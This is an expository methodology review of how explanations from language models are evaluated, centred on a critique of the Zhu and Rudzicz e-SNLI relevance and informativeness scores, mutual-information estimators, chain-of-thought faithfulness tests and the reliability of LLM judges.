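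In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) find the earlier steps that logically support each step in the chain. They then split the information that the earlier text carries about the step into the part from those supporting steps and the part from everything else. They count the second part as unfaithful. Unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model followed its stated reasoning. Because all these quantities take the question as given, they don't count a shortcut straight from a hint in the question to the answer.

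*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that interventions such as deleting or paraphrasing steps can produce a chain that the model would be unlikely to write. The answer might then change because the text is odd. One way to reduce this risk is to sample several chains for the same prompt, take one that led to a different answer, remove its final statement of that answer, and let the model continue. If the model usually adopts the other chain's answer, the chain affects the answer. If it usually returns to its original answer, it may have ignored the chain or solved the problem again, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

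Editing an explanation written after the answer can't change that answer, so one has to edit the input instead. For example, if a model answers that two sentences contradict each other and the reason given is that the man is asleep, one can replace "asleep" with "smiling" and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the explanation probably gives the wrong reason. If it does, the word mattered, but the model may have used it differently from how the explanation describes.

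## Silver labels: the e-SNLI study and what its numbers show

When nobody knows the true value of a score, researchers often compare the score with silver labels, which are automatic or model-made substitutes for the true value. Zhu and Rudzicz compared their relevance and informativeness scores with twelve silver labels. They also published enough detail for readers to check the values in nats, some of which are impossible.

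### Set-up

Zhu and Rudzicz drew 12,000 random items from e-SNLI and used 8,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each item had two explanations. One was an extractive rationale, which kept the words that human annotators had highlighted and replaced the rest with spaces. The other was a free-text explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). ChatGPT's prompt included the correct label, which the annotators had also known. The answer Y was the dataset's label, so the scores don't apply to explanations of a model's own decisions.

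The study used RoBERTa-large, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and Cohere's "small" model to embed the texts. It estimated relevance with InfoNCE and informativeness with V-information. For V-information, the predictor was a single linear layer and the null input was Gaussian noise.

Three of the silver labels compare the explanation with the input directly:

- type overlap, the share of the input's distinct words that also occur in the explanation
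- edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn the input into the explanation, divided by the input's length
- cosine similarity between the two embeddings

The other nine are ratings by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. It received the sentences, the label and the explanation, and rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). Four concern reasoning, such as whether the explanation is convincing, two concern clarity, and three concern relevance to the input or the label.

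### What the two scores tracked

With OpenAI embeddings, average relevance was 3.41 nats for rationales and 2.88 nats for free text. In batches of 64, this means the critic typically assigned the true partner a probability of 47 percent for rationales and 28 percent for free text. Cohere embeddings gave similar values. RoBERTa gave 0.06 nats for rationales and 0.000 nats for free text.

With RoBERTa vectors, the estimator detected no shared information between the free-text explanations and their inputs. This can't be a property of the explanations, because the OpenAI estimate used the same texts. That estimate is a lower bound, so the explanations share at least about 2.9 nats with their inputs, apart from sampling error.

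Zhu and Rudzicz then measured how much of the variance in each score a group of silver labels explains. The table gives percentages. "Text comparison" includes edit distance and cosine similarity but not type overlap.

| Explanation | Embedding | Relevance: text comparison | Relevance: reasoning ratings | Informativeness: text comparison | Informativeness: reasoning ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
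| Free text | Cohere | 60 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Free text | OpenAI | 57 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Free text | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21 |
| Rationale | Cohere | 33 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Rationale | OpenAI | 18 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Rationale | RoBERTa | 1.9 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 19 |

They conclude that relevance is largely about lexical and semantic overlap. The table supports this for free text under two of the embeddings, and their examples support it too. Explanations that mention details from both sentences score high, while those that only describe the task, such as the remark that the picture gives no indication of race, gender or culture, score close to zero.

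If estimated MI is strongly linked to word overlap, the estimator could be measuring information or only detecting shared words. Words copied from the input carry information about it, so a good estimate of MI should rise with overlap. But a paraphrase with entirely different words could carry just as much information, and an estimator that only detected shared words would miss it. The study has no such paraphrases, so its results can't distinguish the two kinds of estimator.

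Relevance in this sense also differs from the relevance that the model judge rated. The judge gave rationales an average rating of 0.52 for relevance to the input and free text 1.39, although rationales scored higher in nats. Rationales are pieces of the input, so they identify it well, but a list of disconnected words does little to explain a label.

The results for informativeness are harder to interpret because the share of variance explained doesn't show the direction of a relationship, and here the direction varies. For free text, informativeness rose with the ratings for coherence, clarity and importance under RoBERTa. Under OpenAI it fell as those ratings rose, and under Cohere it was unrelated to them. For rationales, it fell as the reasoning and relevance ratings rose. The 16 percent for OpenAI free text is therefore no evidence that the score measures good reasoning.

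The paper's comparison of embeddings is also inconsistent. Its text reports that free text is more informative under OpenAI than under RoBERTa, but its table of averages gives −0.002 nats for OpenAI and 0.032 for RoBERTa.

### The claimed trade-off

Zhu and Rudzicz also report a slight trade-off in free-text explanations between information about the input and information about the label, but none in rationales. They base this on the rank correlation between the two scores over the 2,000 test items.

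| Embedding | Free text | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | −0.142 (p < 0.001) | +0.044 (p = 0.049) |
| OpenAI | −0.056 (p = 0.012) | −0.059 (p = 0.009) |
| RoBERTa | −0.050 (p = 0.026) | −0.042 (p = 0.062) |

The largest correlation accounts for 2 percent of the variance in ranks, and the OpenAI correlations account for about 0.3 percent. In the OpenAI results, the correlation is no weaker for rationales than for free text, which contradicts the claimed difference. Only the Cohere result for free text has a p-value below 0.0083, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

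Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish a trade-off, because each item has only one free-text explanation. Some inputs may lead people to write explanations with high relevance and low informativeness. Testing for a trade-off would require several explanations of the same input, to check whether those that reveal more about the input reveal less about the label.

### The test that selected InfoNCE

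Before scoring e-SNLI, Zhu and Rudzicz compared six estimators on correlated Gaussian vectors of 1,024 numbers, with true mutual information of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats. The table gives the estimators' mean squared errors, followed by the variance and average of their relevance estimates on e-SNLI. The last two rows show what an estimator would score if it always gave the same answer.

| Estimator | Squared error, Gaussian data | Variance, e-SNLI | Average estimate, e-SNLI (nats) |
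|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 7.82 | 820 | 119 |
| NWJ | 36.48 | 30 billion | 1.42 million |
| InfoNCE | 41.08 | 0.03 | 2.06 |
| SMILE | 41.53 | 379,000 | 105 |
| MINE | 43.88 | 1,350 | 2.01 |
| DoE | 42,795 | 5,410 | −197 |
| Always 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 6 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

InfoNCE had only slightly less error than an estimator that always returns 0, and about the same error as one that returns 3 percent of the true value. CLUB had the smallest error, but only slightly less than an estimator that always returns 6, the middle of the range. These results do not show that any of the six estimators can measure MI on these data.

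InfoNCE's ceiling explains only part of this. An estimator that was exact up to ln 64 and returned ln 64 for anything higher would have had a squared error of 10.5. With batches of 8, the smallest size tried on e-SNLI, the error would have been 23.4.

A more likely reason is that the test was extremely hard. If the information is spread evenly over 1,024 pairs of numbers, as is usual in this test, each pair has a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14. Abdelaleem and colleagues found the same difficulty when they spread a fixed amount of information over hundreds of hidden quantities. InfoNCE could work better on e-SNLI than on these vectors, because explanations may depend on their inputs in fewer ways, but the test is not evidence that it does.

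Zhu and Rudzicz preferred InfoNCE because its variance was far lower than that of the other estimators. That was a reasonable way to rule out NWJ, which returned more than a million nats. But low variance doesn't show that InfoNCE is accurate, since the two constant estimators have no variance.

### Single scores at and beyond their limits

The highest relevance score for a single explanation is 4.1589, or ln 64, the maximum possible with batches of 64. Explanations that reach this score can't be ranked against each other. The search for the best settings selected batches of 64, the largest size allowed, for five of the six combinations of explanation and embedding.

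The paper's lists of low scores don't contain the lowest ones, and apparently show those closest to zero instead. The lowest relevance in the list for free text is 0.003, but the explanation "it doesn't match the description", in another list, has a relevance of −2.31. The lowest informativeness in the list for rationales is 0.0009, but a rationale elsewhere in the paper has −0.54. Anyone looking for misleading explanations would need the negative scores.

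A more serious problem is that one informativeness score is higher than a correct null predictor would allow. With three equally common labels, such a predictor limits the score of any single explanation to ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but the rationale "man woman" scored 3.56. The null predictor must have given the correct label, contradiction, a probability of at most e^−3.56, or 2.8 percent, when it should have given about 33 percent.

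A null predictor that had only learned the wrong label frequencies can't explain the published scores. Each score sets an upper limit on the probability that the null predictor gave to the true label. With Cohere embeddings, the highest published scores for free text are 3.18 for a contradiction, 2.68 for a neutral pair and 0.97 for an entailment. These scores limit the probabilities to 4.2, 6.9 and 37.9 percent, which add up to 49 percent. For rationales, the limits add up to 82 percent. The probabilities of the three labels must add up to 100 percent, so no fixed null prediction fits either set of scores.

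Either the null predictions varied between cases, which can happen when each case has its own noise vector, or the code computed something other than the formula in the paper. The second possibility seems more likely for free text, because the null predictor's learning rate was 0.000002, probably too low for it to learn very different outputs for different noise vectors in the ten training passes allowed.

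The RoBERTa scores are suspicious in another way. Zhu and Rudzicz plotted relevance against informativeness and measured how cleanly the three labels separate, on a scale from −1 to 1. For free text, the separation was 0.79 with RoBERTa and close to 0 with the other two embeddings. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that RoBERTa places texts with different labels in different regions that a linear classifier can easily separate.

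But informativeness averaged only 0.032 nats, and it would be close to 1.10 nats for all three labels if the classifier could predict the label from almost every explanation. A simpler possibility is that the outputs of both predictors barely depended on their input. The difference between those outputs would then be almost the same for every explanation with a given label, and the plot would show three tight clusters. This could also account for much of the 21 percent of variance that the reasoning ratings explain, if the judge tended to rate explanations of one label higher than those of another.

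### A check against label prediction

The highest average informativeness in the study is 0.208 nats, with Cohere embeddings, and the other averages are close to zero. An earlier experiment suggests that these estimates are far too low. In *e-SNLI*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that predicted the label from the human free-text explanation alone with 96.83 percent accuracy on the test set.

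Fano's inequality converts this accuracy into a minimum for informativeness. The error rate p is 0.0317, and the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with that probability is 0.141 nats. With three equally common labels, the informativeness is therefore at least

1.099 − 0.141 − 0.0317 × ln 2 = 0.94 nats.

This is 85 percent of the maximum, and more than four times the highest average in the later study.

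The comparison isn't exact, because ChatGPT's explanations may reveal the label less often than human ones. Some of the published examples are so vague that they would fit any label. But ChatGPT also knew the label, and in the masking test by Zaninello and colleagues, explanations from a model that had seen the label were more revealing than human ones. The classifiers also differed, since Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the words of the full training set, while Zhu and Rudzicz trained a linear layer on frozen embeddings of 8,000 items. Zhu and Rudzicz's result measures what that linear layer learned and is weak evidence of how much the explanations reveal.

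The annotation rules give a second reason to expect higher values for the rationales. Camburu and colleagues required annotators to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailments and contradictions, but allowed highlights only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. Anyone who can see which sentence the words come from can therefore identify the neutral pairs without understanding the words. With balanced labels, this clue alone provides 0.64 nats of information about the label. Taking the words out of their sentences may hide some of this clue from an embedding model.

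A high value wouldn't mean that the explanations are good, either. Camburu and colleagues removed explanations that followed stock templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and annotators had to rewrite 11 percent of the dataset. The classifier reached its accuracy on the cleaned data, so the wording of ordinary explanations must also contain strong hints about the label. One of their examples begins "There cannot be no person in the park", which reveals a contradiction to a reader who has seen neither the premise nor the hypothesis.

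### What the framework offers

These faults are in the estimates, and most can be fixed without changing the framework. Before it was introduced, researchers mostly scored rationales by comparing their words with those a person had selected, which makes little sense for free text. Relevance and informativeness need no such reference and take little compute. Zhu and Rudzicz report that a pass through the data usually took less than a minute on one modest graphics card, and less than ten minutes with large batches.

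They also warn against treating the model ratings as ground truth, and name human ratings, further datasets and other embedding models as future work. An estimate in nats measures only the amount of information in an explanation, but they argue that the type may matter as much, since some information that is relevant to a decision may be biased or disparaging.

### What silver labels can and can't establish

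Agreement with a silver label is evidence about what a score responds to and how it ranks explanations, but it can't validate the score's value in nats. If an estimator returned 5 nats plus a tenth of the true MI for every explanation, its correlation with any silver label and the share of variance explained would be the same as for a perfect estimator. This is why the study could find sensible patterns in relevance with an estimator that had failed its test on known values.

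The silver label must also measure the right thing. Camburu and colleagues give an example with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts. They compared explanations with two human explanations of the same item. One of their models scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 for a third human explanation. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for 80 items whose label it had predicted correctly, only 35 percent of the explanations were correct.

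Cosine similarity creates a different problem as a silver label in the e-SNLI study, because it is computed from the same vectors as the relevance score. The logarithm of the critic's score is xᵀWe, where W is a trained matrix. If the vectors have length one and W is a multiple of the identity matrix, this equals the cosine similarity times a constant. Any quirk of the embedding, such as placing a negated sentence close to the original, raises both scores, so they can agree when both are wrong.

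Some of the 57 to 60 percent of variance explained is therefore built into the method. How much is unclear, because the study reports edit distance and cosine similarity only as a pair. Computing the cosine similarity with a different embedding model would remove this link, although two embedding models can share weaknesses.

### How reliable model judges are

Ratings by a language model avoid that circularity. For free text, most of the nine ratings also correlated only weakly with each other, which is encouraging because judges often give similar ratings for different qualities. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, human ratings of simplicity and preserved meaning correlated at 0.25, while language models' ratings of the same two qualities correlated at 0.82.

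The most direct evidence on such ratings comes from *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which studied how explanations change when a model's weights are stored at lower precision. In one part, 48 people rated model-written explanations of e-SNLI items for trustworthiness and coherence, and language models rated the same explanations. The model judges mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement with the human raters was weak, sometimes negative, and never statistically significant. However, the explanations differed little in quality, and Wang and colleagues suggest that judges rely on fluency and length in such cases. The result casts doubt on the judges' ability to make fine distinctions, but they may still recognise a plainly bad explanation.

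Agreement with people also depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on twenty datasets with human ratings. GPT-4o's average rank correlation with people was 0.82 on reasoning about school mathematics problems but 0.49 on reasoning about e-SNLI items. Narrow criteria improve agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on three well-defined criteria. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found good agreement on whether explanations of software failures gave the cause and helped with a repair, but less agreement on whether they were brief enough.

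High agreement between model judges doesn't show that they agree with people. On 150 pairs of research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same choice 82 percent of the time, but each matched the human choice only about 64 percent of the time. The human annotators agreed with each other only 44 percent of the time, so part of the disagreement arises because the question has no clear answer.

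A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, because each agreed well with the rest of the panel. A researcher with only one panel would have concluded that the judge was either fairly good or useless, depending on the panel.

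A judge can give stable ratings and still miss changes in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and had seven judges assess whether the claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5 percent of cases when the edit preserved the meaning, but changed it in only 32 percent when the edit altered what the claim asserted, for example by removing "may". On e-SNLI, where a single "not" can reverse a label, such a judge could rate wrong explanations highly.

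A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier work that found this preference and later work that linked it to how familiar the text is. In the e-SNLI study, one OpenAI model rated explanations by another and gave them higher average ratings than the human rationales on all nine statements. Most readers would probably also prefer full sentences to loose words, so the ratings alone don't show a bias.

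Average ratings are more reliable than single ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of single responses correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and the correlations rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. Model ratings are therefore better suited to comparing explainers over hundreds of items than to judging one explanation.

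### A better design

A stronger version of the study would start by having at least three people rate each of a few hundred explanations. The questions should be narrow, such as "Does this reason support the label?" and "Does it add anything to the label?" The report should describe the raters and how well they agreed. A model judge could then rate the remaining explanations, provided its ratings matched the human ratings on this task.

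The researchers would also plant explanations whose effect on each score is known in advance. The table assumes that there are three equally common labels, that the input determines the label, and that the researchers apply the estimator to each collection of planted explanations separately.

| Planted collection | True relevance | True informativeness | Expected human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of the correct label only | 1.10 nats | 1.10 nats | Low |
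| Explanations swapped at random between items with the same label | At most 1.10 nats | Unchanged | Low |
| Paraphrases with few words in common with the original | Unchanged, if the paraphrase keeps every detail | Unchanged, on the same condition | Unchanged |

The first two collections show whether the estimates are right and the raters are paying attention. The paraphrases test whether relevance measures more than shared words. If the estimate drops sharply for the paraphrases, the 60 percent of variance explained by text comparison is a sign that the estimator is shallow.

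Planted explanations can also test the judge. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), which studies explanations meant to reconcile two contradictory statements, tested its judge on explanations that looked relevant but didn't resolve the contradiction. The judge rejected almost all of them.

Finally, partial correlations can show whether a score agrees with human ratings for a trivial reason. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables a and b are related once a third variable c has been taken into account:

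(r_ab − r_ac r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

Suppose relevance has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, and word overlap has a correlation of 0.77 with relevance and 0.60 with the ratings. The partial correlation between relevance and the ratings, controlling for word overlap, is then only 0.07, so relevance would add almost nothing to a count of shared words in predicting the ratings. We also need to control for the label and the length of the explanation. In the summary study, Narayanan found that the judge's ratings correlated with length, but removing the effect of length only lowered the share of their variance due to differences between summarising systems from 0.395 to 0.369.

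With 300 rated explanations, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.31. That many explanations are enough to detect a relationship, but too few to rank two estimators whose correlations with human ratings differ by 0.05.
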